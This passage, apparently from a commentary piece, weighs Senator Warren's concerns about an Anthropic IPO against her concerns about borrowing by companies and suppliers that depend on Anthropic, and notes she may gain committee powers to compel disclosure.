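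The strongest reply to this is that Anthropic can use the new money to sign more contracts, and its suppliers can borrow more against those. The IPO therefore makes a failure less likely in the next few years but could make a later one bigger. It also moves some of the risk from suppliers and lenders to shareholders. That may make banks safer, but the shareholders include people who own the stock through retirement funds, the savers Warren wants to protect.

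Warren's concern about the industry's borrowing is more convincing than her concern about the IPO. A prospectus shows what Anthropic owes, but not who has lent money to the companies that depend on Anthropic. Her June bill would require some of that information to be collected. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress next year, which would normally put Warren in line to chair the Banking Committee. The committee can compel companies to answer questions, which she cannot do by writing to them as a senator.
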